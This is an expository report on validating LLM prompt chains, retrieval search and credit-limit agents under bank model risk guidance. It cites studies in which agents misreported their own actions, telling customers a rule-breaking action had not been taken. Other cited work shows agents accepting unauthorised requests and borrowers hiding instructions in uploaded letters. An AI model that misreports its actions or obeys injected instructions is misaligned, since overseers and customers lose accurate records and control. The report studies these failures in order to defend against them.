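Treating the base LLM as the model would let one inventory entry cover every tool that runs on it, but a failure in any other component can still produce a wrong output. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument, drawing on experience of validating such systems at financial institutions. The LLM's scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are still worth checking, because an LLM that can't find a number in a balance sheet shouldn't be in the chain.

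The fault may be in a prompt. If the second prompt has the LLM divide debt by sales when the bank's policy is to divide by earnings, the firm with $2.4 million of debt, $800,000 of earnings and $6.1 million of sales gets a ratio of 0.39 instead of 3. A better LLM would not fix this, because it would follow the wrong instruction more reliably.

An LLM's error rate also depends heavily on the task. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that when GPT-4o planned the work for later steps, it introduced a mistake in 11% of cases on one set of test problems and 40% on another.

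Testing one call with its prompt is more informative, because developers can see from the mistakes which prompt to fix. This works well for extraction but can be hard for other steps. Developers of multi-step pipelines often know only whether the final result was right, according to *ADOPT* (2025), which presents a method for tuning all of a pipeline's prompts together.

A pipeline can also give a wrong result when every call follows its prompt. Suppose the first prompt says to copy figures exactly as printed. One firm's balance sheet is in thousands of dollars and shows debt of 2,400, while its tax return is in dollars and shows earnings of 800,000. The first call copies both figures correctly, and the second divides them and gets 0.003 instead of 3. The third then gives the firm a 1, the safest grade, because it appears to have almost no debt. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness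 in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes this kind of failure in asset management, where every component behaves as specified and no audit of the components would find the problem.

A test of the whole chain would probably catch the mix-up of units, because a grade of 1 is plainly wrong for that firm. It also covers the prompts, the sampling settings and the code that passes results along. *Recursive Governance* makes the same case for agents, arguing that such a "model" is more than the network's weights. But when a whole-chain test produces a wrong final grade, it doesn't show which call failed.

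In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC asked developers to evaluate a model's components and "its overall functioning", along with the effect of its results on any other model that uses them as inputs.

Even then, whether the chain is accurate enough depends on how the bank uses the grades. Suppose the chain is off by one grade in 10% of files, too high as often as too low. These errors nearly cancel out in a quarterly report on the average grade of 1,000 borrowers. But if the bank declines every borrower graded 7 or worse, it will turn away some firms that deserve a 6 and lend to some that deserve a 7.

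The best inventory entry is the pipeline in one use, and validators test the calls as components of it. A chain with three uses then needs three entries, but validators need to test the shared parts only once. The extra work for each use is mostly choosing the right cases and deciding how many errors the bank can accept.

### How mistakes add up in the rating chain

Suppose the lending department adds a fourth call in front of the other three, to turn scanned accounts into text. Each of the four steps is right 97% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all four are right is

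0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885

About 115 of every 1,000 borrowers get a grade that rests on at least one mistake, although no single step makes more than 30 mistakes per 1,000. With only three calls, the chain would be right 91.3% of the time.

The steps are unlikely to fail independently. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) uses the same formula but treats it as a rough guide, because an early misreading tends to spoil everything that depends on it, and warns that the true figure can be higher or lower. It can be only slightly lower, because even if the four steps never failed on the same file, 4 × 3% = 12% of files would contain a mistake and the chain would be right 88% of the time. It can be much higher, up to 97% if the four steps always failed on the same files.

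Files that are hard for one step are often hard for the others. Suppose 10% of the files are poor scans, on which each step is right 79% of the time, and each step is right 99% of the time on the rest. Each step still averages 97%. The chain gets 96% (0.99⁴) of the clean files and 39% (0.79⁴) of the poor scans right, or 90% of all files. That is better than the formula predicts, but a validator who reported only the average would hide that the chain gets most poor scans wrong. If the smallest firms send the worst scans, their grades are the least reliable.

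Running a step several times and taking the majority answer reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If the extraction call misreads a figure at random in 3% of runs, two or more of three runs will be wrong in only about 0.3% of files. But if it always misreads one accounting firm's layout, all three runs will return the same wrong figure. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) uses this distinction to argue that mistakes in LLM output don't simply compound.

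Some mistakes don't change the final grade. If the first call misreads the debt as $2.42 million, the ratio is 3.03 and the grade is still a 4. If half of the files with a mistake still get the right grade, the four-step chain gives the right grade 94% of the time.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured what happens to mistakes in a chain much like this one. Their first LLM call extracted figures from company filings, the second computed changes and ratios, the third wrote a report, and the fourth checked the report for internal consistency without seeing the filings. They planted 346 wrong figures in the first step's output, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40%. They asked GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the filings, to flag suspicious claims. It caught 72% of the planted errors in the first step's output but only 51% in the last step's. In one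 case, a cost was given as $71.2 billion when the correct figure was $63.1 billion. The error became "an 8.3% YoY increase" and then part of a sentence about supply chains, which the reviewing step approved.

The placement of checks made a large difference. With no checks, 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final report, so later steps corrected or dropped many of them. A program that compared the figures with reference data lowered this to 58.4% when it ran only at the end, and to 16.2% when it ran after every step and passed corrections on. The comparison is a little unfair to the final check, which could flag an error but couldn't get it fixed, whereas a bank could send the file back. A bank also has no reference data for a new borrower, though it can search the accounts for each number that the first call returns. The LLMs were also small, and newer systems have overtaken them. The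 finding about placement should hold up better than the percentages, because a step that receives only the previous step's text can't check it against the source.

A validator can separate the errors that the grading call introduces from those already in its input. Modellers of conventional loan losses have a similar problem, since their forecasts depend on someone else's forecast of the economy. Satchell (2026), in an *Editor's Letter* for the Journal of Risk Model Validation, describes a solution by Krishan Kumar Sharma of Citi. Sharma back-tests the core models and the entire system separately, then attributes the difference in error to the economic forecast.

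For the rating chain, the validator would test the grading call on hand-checked figures, then on the figures the earlier calls produced. If the grades match those of experienced credit officers in 92 of 100 files in the first test and 85 in the second, the earlier calls reduced agreement by seven percentage points. The result may also show that the second call, which only divides numbers, should be a spreadsheet formula. A validator who approved only the base LLM would not have considered this.

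### A wrong answer from the policy search

The policy search uses an LLM only once, to write the answer, but other parts shape what it writes. Suppose section 12 of the lending manual allows leases with at least seven years to run, but section 31 requires fifteen for restaurants. An officer asks whether the bank accepts a restaurant's nine-year lease. The search ranks section 12 first and section 31 fourth, and the software passes only the top three passages to the LLM. The LLM reads section 12 correctly, cites it and answers yes. If the software had passed four passages, the LLM could have said no.

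None of the parts that caused this error is an estimator in the usual sense. The document store is text, and the passage limit is a number that a developer entered. The search does compute similarity scores, but only to pick passages. If the bank had listed only the LLM as a model, the validator would have tested the only part that worked correctly.

Settings like these can matter a good deal. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested different passage sizes on 500 questions with known answers. With a size setting of 80, 23 questions lost their answer while the software was preparing the documents, before the search. With a setting of 140, only three did. When the limit was raised from two passages to five, the search found the right passage for 83% of questions, up from 73%. But answer quality peaked at three passages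 and then fell, probably because the extra text interfered. So a higher limit would fix the restaurant question but might make other answers worse.

Other systems are less sensitive. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025), accuracy stayed between 57% and 59% across nearly every combination of passage size and number of passages. It dropped to 54% only when the passages were long and the LLM received just three of them. A validator therefore has to vary these settings to find out whether they matter.

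Finding the right document isn't enough either. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) reports that in long financial filings, a common failure is that the search finds the correct filing but misses the page with the answer, so the LLM extrapolates from what it has. The search will also score last year's section on leases almost the same as this year's if the old manual is still in the store. For *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) built a test set from 355 versions of amended UK legislation. They note that ordinary retrieval systems usually return every version with similar scores, so the answer can be arbitrary.

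When a pipeline gives a wrong answer, someone has to work out which part to fix. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule based on two scores. Context recall measures whether the retrieved passages contained what the answer needed, and faithfulness measures whether the passages support the answer. If recall is low, the search failed, regardless of faithfulness. If recall is adequate but faithfulness is low, the LLM failed. If both are adequate, the reference answer may be wrong, and a person should review the case. On 600 simulated wrong answers, the rule attributed 306 to the search and 260 to the LLM, left 34 undecided, and agreed with the planted cause 91% of the time. Real errors are probably messier than simulated ones.

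The restaurant answer needed two passages, but the LLM received only one, so recall was 0.5 while faithfulness was perfect. The rule correctly places the fault in the search. Applying it required the validator to examine what passed between the parts of the system, which a test of final answers would not cover.

### When a change makes a new model

In 2011 the agencies said that material changes to a model should also be validated, but they didn't define "material". In 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other agencies wrote only that the timing and nature of validation vary with, among other things, the frequency and scope of model changes. Developers of a regression know they have changed it when it has new variables or coefficients, but an LLM pipeline's developers may change something every week.

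A prompt does much the same job as the choice of variables in a regression. Bhattacharyya and colleagues include the prompt in the model specification that validators review, along with the settings that control how the LLM picks tokens. By that logic, rewording a prompt changes the model, and because it also changes what later calls receive, the developers need to retest the whole chain. A bank wouldn't run a full validation to correct a spelling, so it needs a quicker way to check whether a change matters.

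The same small change in temperature, a sampling setting, could be harmless in one part of a system and serious in another. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran five LLMs on three financial tasks, 16 times for each combination of LLM, task and temperature. At a temperature of 0, two small LLMs produced identical text every time. At 0.2, one of them repeated its answers to questions about company filings in only 56% of runs, while its database queries stayed identical. A much larger LLM repeated its answers to the filing questions in only 12.5% of runs, even at 0.

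Khatchadourian and Franco measured repeatability and not accuracy, as they acknowledge. Their conclusion that banks should use small LLMs for work such as credit decisions goes too far, because a chain that reads last year's column instead of this year's every time is perfectly repeatable but wrong.

Writers on the subject single out a new LLM version more often than any other change, whether the bank or the vendor introduces it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) lists it as a trigger for revalidation, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests that it should trigger tests that the system must pass before release. An LLM that scores higher on benchmarks can still break a chain. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test of moves between versions of Claude, in which some versions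 returned empty data structures, one wrapped its output in an extra layer, and another wrote code in the wrong programming language. The rating chain could fail, for example, if its second call needs a list of figures and receives an empty one.

The document store is a harder case, because it resembles both input data and part of the model. Banks don't revalidate a default model when a new borrower's accounts arrive, and they shouldn't revalidate the policy search each time a manager amends a paragraph of the manual. They should check the system's answers to the questions that the paragraph covers. Rebuilding the whole index is a stronger reason to revalidate. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) warns that a rebuild can change the answers even when the LLM, the prompt and the API version stay the same, and that average accuracy may not show the change.

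Suppose a change to the rating chain raises the number of test files it grades correctly from 450 to 455 out of 500, or from 90% to 91%. The change could have corrected 35 files and introduced errors in 30 others. The validator should also run the old version twice on the same files. If the two runs differ on 20 files, some of the 65 differences between the old and new versions are due to chance.

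Developers call this kind of comparison a regression test, and it costs the bank less than validating the whole chain again. Payzun and colleagues recommend one after any change to the LLM, the embedding model, the search, a prompt template or the code that connects them. The test set should include known failures, high-risk scenarios and cases that the bank has already accepted. If only a few grades change and none of those changes matters much, the earlier validation still stands. If many grades change, the update is material and the bank should validate the chain again.

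For conventional models, the 2011 text describes a test in which the bank compares the old and adjusted models side by side against real outcomes. If the adjusted model doesn't do better, it probably needs more work. For credit grades, this test requires at least a year of default data.

The bank can classify some changes without testing. If it starts using the grades to set interest rates, or replaces the ten-point scale with a default probability, the old evidence doesn't cover the new use or output. The bank should treat the result as a new model even if every prompt but the last is the same.

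For regression tests, a bank needs records of which prompt, LLM version, settings and documents produced each answer. According to *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*, part of Risk.net's 2026 study of 44 banks, almost one-third have partly automated their testing of generative AI. The same study found that a third keep no logs for their generative AI models.

### Two published frameworks

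Bhattacharyya and colleagues divide the validation of generative AI into eleven reviews. Six concern conceptual soundness, including the choice of LLM, the prompts and settings, and a comparison with alternatives. They want developers to show that a simpler method, such as one that copies the key sentences, would be inadequate. The other five concern outcomes: performance, robustness, weak spots, hallucination and toxic language.

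For a retrieval system, they recommend measuring faithfulness, answer relevance and context relevance. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved passages support. If an answer from the policy search makes five statements and the passages support four, its faithfulness is 0.8. Answer relevance is how well the answer fits the question, and context relevance is how well the passages fit it. To test robustness, a validator can misspell words in the question or shuffle the passages and check whether the meaning of the answer changes.

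The paper describes three automated ways to look for hallucination. One uses a classifier to score whether each part of the answer contradicts the source. Another asks the LLM the same question several times and treats disagreement as a warning. The third has an LLM pick out the main facts in an answer, write questions about them, answer those questions separately and compare the results. All three can be wrong, so people should review a sample and work out how far to trust the scores. The framework sets no pass marks, and the paper reports no test results.

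Bhattacharyya and colleagues assess the application as a whole in its particular use, although many of their tests look at its parts. A bank has to decide what counts as the model before it can apply one of their suggested controls, which keeps a person in the loop by not letting a generative model's output feed any automated workflow. If each call in the rating chain is a model, this control forbids the chain, because the first call's output goes straight into the second. If the whole chain is the model, the control applies only to the grade, and a loan officer's review of the grade satisfies it.

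Maheshwari's *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* (Journal of Risk Model Validation, 2026) tests a real system that uses an LLM to reduce the many false alerts banks get when they screen names against government sanctions lists. Maheshwari applies the principles of the 2011 guidance and of SS1/23, and adds three measures as indirect evidence that the LLM reasons reliably: prompt variance, stability and human alignment. For this kind of system, they would roughly mean how much its decisions change when somebody rewords the prompt, whether they stay the same from run to run, and how often they match an analyst's.

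Maheshwari concludes that generative AI improved precision, the share of alerts that are real matches, and made the process easier to audit. Precision alone would not be enough to approve such a system, because it can rise even when the LLM closes real matches by mistake. The validator has to count those matches too. Suppose 1,000 alerts include ten real matches, so precision is 1%, and the LLM closes 800 alerts. If all ten real matches are among the 200 that remain, precision rises to 5%. If the LLM has closed one of them, precision still rises to 4.5%, but the bank may pay a sanctioned company.

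Some real matches may never reach the LLM because the name search before it did not raise an alert. Tests of the LLM's decisions can't find these matches. To find them, the validator would have to insert known sanctioned names at the start of the screening process and count how many are flagged at the end, which means validating the whole process as one unit.

Controls around an LLM can also change the error rate more than the choice of LLM does. *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management*, published in the Journal of Operational Risk, reports that its framework cut the hallucination rate from 14.2% to 3.1% in a pilot. If the LLM stayed the same throughout, testing it without the controls would have overstated the system's error rate more than fourfold.

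### What the pipelines share

Under both frameworks, a bank validates one application at a time. It could follow either framework for every pipeline and still miss the aggregate risk that the US agencies told banks to consider in 2011 and again in 2026.

Suppose the bank checks the rating chain against its conventional default model, and both take their debt figures from the same extraction call. If the call misreads $2.4 million as $4.2 million, both will rate the firm as riskier than it is, so their agreement would be little evidence that the rating is right. The 2011 guidance recommends such comparisons but warns that a close match can give false comfort.

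Sharing an LLM creates a similar dependence. Suppose ten tools each have a 3% chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, three or more will fail in the same month only about 0.3% of the time. If they always fail together for the same reason, all ten will fail in the same month 3% of the time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* recommends cautiously assuming a correlation of about 1 for agents that share an LLM, with no credit for spreading the risk across several agents.

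If the vendor withdraws the LLM, every tool built on it stops at once, so it is right to assume that the tools fail together. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for reading errors, because the same LLM's error rate varies widely between tasks and a badly worded prompt harms only the tool that uses it. In either case, the bank can't estimate the dependence between tools unless each inventory entry names the LLM version, embedding model and document store the tool uses. The base LLM therefore belongs in the inventory as a component that many models share, although approving it is little evidence that any of those models works.

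## Tool-using agents: systems that act as well as estimate

A prompt chain or retrieval system produces an output for somebody to read, such as a grade or an answer about leases, whereas the limit agent changes how much a customer may borrow. In the 2011 US text, whoever reads a model's report takes any action that follows. An agent can estimate, decide and act in a single run without anyone seeing the estimate.

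Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, say in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that an agent's "outputs are actions, not estimates". A wrong estimate from an ordinary credit model does no harm until somebody uses it, which gives staff a chance to catch it. If the default-probability model understates a firm's risk, the loan officer who reads the result on Monday may know that the firm has just lost its main customer. But if the limit agent raises the firm's credit line on Sunday night, the firm can draw the extra $25,000 before Monday. The bank can then lower the line, but it has already lent the money. Nagaraj and Lee therefore want banks to focus more on how far an agent's action reaches and whether they can undo it than on how far an estimate was off.

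Banks have long used software that declines card payments within milliseconds based on a fraud score. In those systems, a written rule turns the score into an action, and a validator can read that rule. In the limit agent, an LLM decides what action to take, and no document contains the rule it follows.

### One credit line, step by step

Suppose a printing firm has a $50,000 credit line and earns $300,000 a year. It owes $300,000 on a bank loan and $600,000 on an equipment loan, so its debt is three times its earnings. Let the bank's default-probability model be the simple regression z = −4 + 0.5x, where x is that ratio. The correct answer for this firm is a 7.6% chance of default within a year. One night the limit agent reviews the account:

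1. It reads the account data and finds that the firm uses most of its credit line and pays on time.
2. It opens the record of the bank loan but not that of the equipment loan.
3. It calls the default-probability model with debt of $300,000 and earnings of $300,000. The ratio is 1, and the model returns 2.9%.
4. It treats 2.9% as low and concludes that the firm can carry more debt.
5. It raises the line to $75,000, the largest increase it can make without a loan officer's approval.

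The default-probability model gave the right answer for a firm with $300,000 of debt, but this firm's debt is not $300,000. The agent made four choices around the model, and someone must be accountable for each.

| The agent's choice | What can go wrong | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call the model | It skips the call, or repeats it with other figures until the result looks better | The agent's owner |
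| Which inputs to pass | It leaves out $600,000 of debt | The agent's owner, and the model's owner if nothing checks incoming data |
| How to read the result | It applies a one-year probability to a line that the bank reviews every three years | The agent's owner, with the staff who set credit policy |
| What to do to the credit line | It makes four raises of $25,000 in a month | The agent's owner, and whoever set its permissions |

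Misreading the result can cause a large error. If the firm has a 7.6% chance of default in each of three years, its chance of defaulting within the three years is 1 − 0.924³, or about 21%. The last row shows a gap in the controls. If the $25,000 cap applies to each change and not to the total, the agent can add $100,000 without approval.

The model's owner can defend the 7.6% but can't be expected to explain the 2.9%, so the bank also needs a named owner for the agent. The opinion article in American Banker asks whether a bank could name the individual, not the committee, accountable for each agent in its critical processes. For the limit agent, the natural choice is the manager who would be accountable for a loan officer with the same authority. In the United States, the model risk guidance covers the default-probability model, which worked, but not the agent, which didn't.

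### How an agent can misuse a sound model

The guidance applies to the agent indirectly, through its concept of misuse. The Federal Reserve and OCC have treated wrong use of a sound model as a source of model risk since 2011, and neither the old text nor the new one limits misuse to human users. In the printing firm's review, for example, an unvalidated agent passed bad data to a validated model.

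A validator who reviews the default-probability model for its new use therefore has good reason to examine the agent's calls to it. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents that help staff with validation. In that setting, the bank has to govern the agent itself, and the models under review stay in scope.

This route covers only agents that call a conventional model. If the LLM judged creditworthiness by itself, there would be no such model to misuse.

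The agencies' advice on using models also assumes a human user. They say effective use depends on a clear understanding of a model's limitations, and that feedback from users improves later versions. A loan officer who sees an estimate of 2.9% for a firm that is visibly struggling may call the modelling team. A developer can write the model's limitations into the agent's instructions, but only testing will show whether the LLM stays within them.

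Controlling what reaches the model is safer. The agent could send only a customer number, and ordinary software could then fetch the debt and earnings from the bank's records, so that the LLM cannot leave out the equipment loan. The same software could refuse types of customers for which the bank never validated the model, and log every call so that the bank can spot repeated attempts. Even with these controls, the agent could misread the model's result.

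The log would also help the model's owner interpret routine monitoring. Suppose 3% of the bank's 10,000 small-business customers default each year, and the agent calls the model only for the 2,000 it finds doubtful, of whom 8% default. A report on scored customers would show the default rate rising from 3% to 8% even though neither the model nor the economy had changed.

### One model, a delegated employee, or something new

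People who work on model risk classify agents in three broad ways: as a single model, as software or a delegated employee that uses models, or as a new kind of thing that needs its own rules.

The case for treating the agent as a single model is that errors can arise between its parts. The regression and the tools worked, but the LLM made a mistake between them, so only a test of the whole run would find it. The UK and Canadian definitions also lead to treating the agent as one model. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) shows how a validator could test a whole agent and still locate the fault. It separates what the agent observes, what it believes about facts it can't observe, what it forecasts, what it does, and how well the result serves the bank's goals. Beliefs, forecasts, actions and goals each get their own test.

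To test beliefs, the bank could require the limit agent to state how likely it is that a firm is sound, strained or failing before it touches the credit line. Say the agent answers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the firm turns out to be strained. The Brier score, one of Dixon's measures, adds the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the truth:

(0.7 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 1.14

Scores range from 0 for a perfect answer to 2 for the worst possible one. Giving each state a probability of one third would score 0.67, so on this firm the limit agent did worse than if it had assigned equal probabilities. Averaged over hundreds of firms, the score measures how accurate the agent's probabilities are, separately from whether it sets sensible credit lines.

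Dixon tried the method on an agent that inferred the state of financial markets and chose a portfolio. The agent kept assigning a high probability to a "crisis" while markets were fairly calm, probably because that category covered several kinds of uncertainty. A validator who looked only at returns could have missed this. The test is limited because Dixon chose the possible states in advance and a known formula turned the stated probabilities into a portfolio. The limit agent has no such formula, so its actions could be inconsistent with its stated probabilities, even if those were careful.

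The argument for treating an agent as a delegated employee is that banks have always let people act on model results without validating the people. A loan officer who may change credit lines by up to $25,000 has training, a written limit, a supervisor and an audit trail, and the bank could give the limit agent much the same. These controls could apply whether or not the agent counts as a model. The OCC's framework for examiners offers some support for this approach, since examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, according to Morrison Foerster.

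Some experimental evidence supports strict limits on an agent's authority. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a design called Authority-Inference Separation, in which the agent can only propose a transaction and conventional software checks the mandate and approvals before allowing it. An agent without such checks accepted all 36 attempts to get it to take an unauthorised action. With the rules written in its prompt, it accepted 20. Under the separated design it accepted none, and all eight legitimate requests still went through. The test was small, but the software checks were clearly more effective in it than the rules in the prompt.

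An agent differs from staff in scale and in how reliably it can explain its decisions. An officer who overlooks equipment loans does so on perhaps thirty files a month, while the agent can repeat the mistake across the loan book overnight. A supervisor can question the officer, but an LLM asked for its reasons will write a plausible account that may not match what happened. The agent may also fail a test it passed the day before, whereas ordinary software will normally pass again.

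Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for a separate approach in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Hsu formerly headed the OCC as Acting Comptroller of the Currency. The group argues that banks, vendors and supervisors have no common way to state what an agent may do. It proposes a profile for each deployed agent, containing a claim that testers can disprove. The claim covers how much the agent does alone, where it may operate, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it.

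The paper's scale runs from T0 (read-only) to T4 (acts without approval inside limits that software enforces). The limit agent would probably be a T3, since it handles the whole task but passes larger changes to a person. Its profile would fail if the agent's login allowed a $100,000 change and only the prompt prohibited it, or if the approval log showed loan officers accepting every request without review. The paper is a working draft that describes a method but reports no results from using it, and the profile leaves out fairness and explainability, both of which matter in lending.

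A bank should test the limit agent as one model, because nobody can judge its credit lines without running all of it. The bank should control the agent's actions as it would those of an officer with delegated authority, and enforce the cap in software, because testing shows how often the agent goes wrong but doesn't prevent errors. The case for wholly separate rules is weaker, as most of what goes into a profile could go into a detailed inventory entry. The best reason for a shared format is that one bank alone can't make its entries comparable with those of other banks.

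### Which validation steps still work

Comparing estimates with outcomes works for the default-probability model, since each firm either defaults or doesn't. It is much harder for an agent that sets credit lines. If the agent halves a firm's line and the firm then fails, the cut may have been prudent or may have caused the failure, and the bank never learns what would have happened without it. The bank can run an experiment instead. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 accounts to the agent and 1,000 to its old rule. After a year, the agent's accounts have earned $1.9 million in interest and lost $800,000, and the others have earned $1.7 million and lost $750,000, so the agent is ahead by $150,000. But the LLM may change during that year, and the experiment provides little evidence about rare, very costly mistakes.

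Validators can more easily check whether an agent followed the rules, because they can often know the right action in advance. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, built a simulated retail bank with a manual of rules based on EU law, such as a 14-day right to withdraw from a credit agreement. The agents could use thirteen tools that changed records, and the simulation did not block forbidden actions. Huyut ran each of four LLMs on 156 cases with each of five versions of the harness. The harness is the code around an LLM that determines what it sees, which tools it can use and who checks its actions. A program scored all 3,120 runs from a record of the agents' actions.

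One LLM handled 82.1% of cases correctly when it had to search for the rules and 93.6% when a second copy of the same LLM reviewed each action. Another LLM did about equally well in every harness. The reviewer cut violations overall from 9.6% of runs to 6.4%, but agents were right about the 14-day rule two times in three with or without it. Huyut suggests that the reviewer made the same mistake with dates as the agent.

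In an exploratory analysis, Huyut also found that 26% of violations came with a message telling the customer that the bank had *not* taken the action. A validator who read only the conversations would have marked those cases as correct refusals. Huyut concludes that banks should validate the LLM and its harness together and should read the action log. The agents were mid-sized LLMs that a bank can run on its own computers, with their reasoning mode switched off. The error rates may therefore not carry over to the strongest systems, but the advice to read the log should.

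Repeatability needs a more careful definition for agents, because two runs can reach the same decision through different steps. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 runs on invented financial tasks. In one set-up, where the agent investigated errors in trading data, it reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases but used its tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, all three runs quarantined a trade with a negative price, but only one also called the tool that alerts a person.

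A different order of lookups may be harmless, but a validator of the limit agent should compare which records the agent opened and what it passed to the default-probability model across runs. If one run in three misses the equipment loan and all three still leave the line unchanged, they agree only by luck. Khatchadourian's logs did not consistently keep the inputs to each call, so this comparison wasn't possible in the study. The software also recorded a preset decision whenever it couldn't read the agent's answer, which may have made the decisions look more consistent than they were.

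The chance that all of an agent's runs agree also depends on the number of runs. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that picks one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The chance that all its runs agree is 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, for three runs, but only 43% for eight. A bank that compares two agents this way therefore has to run both the same number of times.

An agent can have a fixed purpose, but someone has to maintain it. If a manager adds "favour customers who also hold deposits with us" to the limit agent's instructions, the credit tool becomes partly a sales tool, and the people who approve models may never learn of the change. As a remedy, *Recursive Governance* proposes a register of approved prompts and software that suspends any agent whose running prompt doesn't match the register.

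The inventory entry is the hardest part to apply to agents. A regression's entry stays accurate between reviews, but an agent chooses some of its inputs at run time, and a vendor's update can make its validation out of date overnight. There may also be very many agents. Hsu and colleagues cite a report by the bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building them. For agents built on a shared internal platform, they suggest giving the platform its own profile, which would limit what any agent built there can do. Each agent's entry could then be short, but if one agent exceeded the limit, all the entries would become invalid.

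### Tracking agents, pricing their harm and recording their decisions

*Recursive Governance* proposes replacing the static inventory with a live graph in which each agent is a point and an arrow runs from every agent to those that use its output. If one fails a test, software blocks everything downstream of it. The method also rates each agent from an impact score I (1 to 10), an autonomy score A (1 to 5) and a tool score T, which rises with the number and danger of its tools up to a limit of 20:

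R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The limit agent might get an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 4, because staff see only the exceptions. Its three read-only tools add 0.5 each to its tool score, and the power to make credit decisions adds 5, for a total of 6.5. R is 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 6.5 = 19.4. This puts the agent in the middle tier, which runs from 15.2 to 28.5. If the bank also let the agent make wire transfers, R would rise only to 21.4. The score would fully reflect the new danger only if somebody remembered to raise the impact rating.

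The evidence for the graph is a simulation of 17 invented agents with synthetic data and no LLM. When one agent failed, the software blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. The blocking rule requires this result, so the simulation shows that the code works, but not that the method makes a bank safer. The rule also works in only one direction. It would correctly stop the limit agent if the default-probability model failed a test, but if the limit agent fed bad data to a working model, nothing in the graph would alert the model's owner.

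Nagaraj, who also co-wrote *Recursive Governance*, and Lee adapt the expected-loss formula for loans. They replace the chance of default, the share lost and the amount owed with the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how much it can reach. The probability depends on the number of steps T at which harm could occur and the chance h of harm at each:

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

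Suppose the limit agent's nightly run has five such steps, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of going wrong, so P is about 0.5%. A wrong raise costs $10,000 on average if nobody catches it. Staff catch half of these errors in time and can reverse 80% of those, which reduces the average cost by 40%, to a severity of $6,000. If one mistake reaches 200 accounts, the expected harm is 0.005 × $6,000 × 200, about $6,000 a night.

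Multiplying averages like this can badly understate the danger, because one event may worsen all three factors. A borrower could hide instructions to the agent in an uploaded letter that might cause a bad action, widen its reach and help it escape detection. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, expected harm was 2.1 times what the separate averages implied. Attacks occurred in only 3% of runs but accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of runs. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them from a real system, so the figures show how the formula behaves but not how risky agents are. *Belief at Risk* (2026) takes a related mathematical approach, deriving the range of losses that could result when an agent acts on its uncertain beliefs.

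Nagaraj and Lee also argue that a bank can't hold capital against an agent's harm as it does against loan losses, because money can't undo a leak of customer records. They prove that detection alone can't make irreversible harm acceptable, assuming no review can stop the action beforehand. That proof doesn't cover the limit agent's larger changes, because an officer approves them first. It does cover smaller changes once the customer has drawn the money, so a cap on the total the agent can add matters more than a morning review.

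Researchers have recorded little about what trading agents do. Ren and colleagues list five things a reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision: the inputs and when they arrived, the reasoning, the link between an order and the intention behind it, the LLM version and settings, and any human intervention. None of the studies they survey recorded more than three. They call their classifications provisional because they read some of the studies only in summary. As a remedy, they propose an audit agent that works only from records it cannot alter.

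They also rank evidence, with the agent's own explanation last. In their invented example, the agent's books show 3,000 shares while the broker's statement shows 2,800. The limit agent's equivalent of the broker's statement is the bank's loan ledger. A complete log of the printing firm's review could still look sound, since it would show a bank loan, a low default probability and an increase within the cap. The reviewer would have to compare the log with the ledger to notice the equipment loan that the agent never opened.

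## Vendor APIs and general-purpose assistants: models the bank does not control

Every test of the limit agent assumes that the bank is still running the system the validator approved. A bank that reaches its LLM through a vendor API can't be sure of that, because the vendor may replace the model. The bank has even less control over the assistant, a finished product whose vendor also writes the system prompt.

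### Buying a model doesn't take it out of scope

US guidance has covered purchased models since at least 2011, when the OCC and the Federal Reserve wrote that validation "applies equally" to models a bank develops and models it buys. The agencies knew that vendors keep parts of their products secret, but told banks to follow the same principles with a somewhat modified process.

Banks were to obtain evidence from the vendor of how the product worked and what it was for, along with test results and a clear statement of the product's limitations. They were also to find out what data the vendor had used and judge how well it represented their own situation.

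The bank had to do the rest of the validation itself. Suppose a vendor sells a default score for small firms but won't disclose the formula. A validator can raise one firm's debt by 10% and leave everything else unchanged. If the default probability rises from 4.0% to 4.4%, that looks reasonable, but if it falls, or jumps to 15%, the validator would ask the vendor why. The agencies expected banks to rely more on this kind of test, called sensitivity analysis, when they couldn't see the code. They also expected more benchmarking, which here means scoring the same firms with another model. Later, the bank compares the scores with defaults among its own borrowers, since a score that works for the vendor's other customers may not work for this bank.

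The agencies also wanted banks to plan for losing the product and to keep as much knowledge of it in-house as possible, in case the vendor closed or either side ended the contract.

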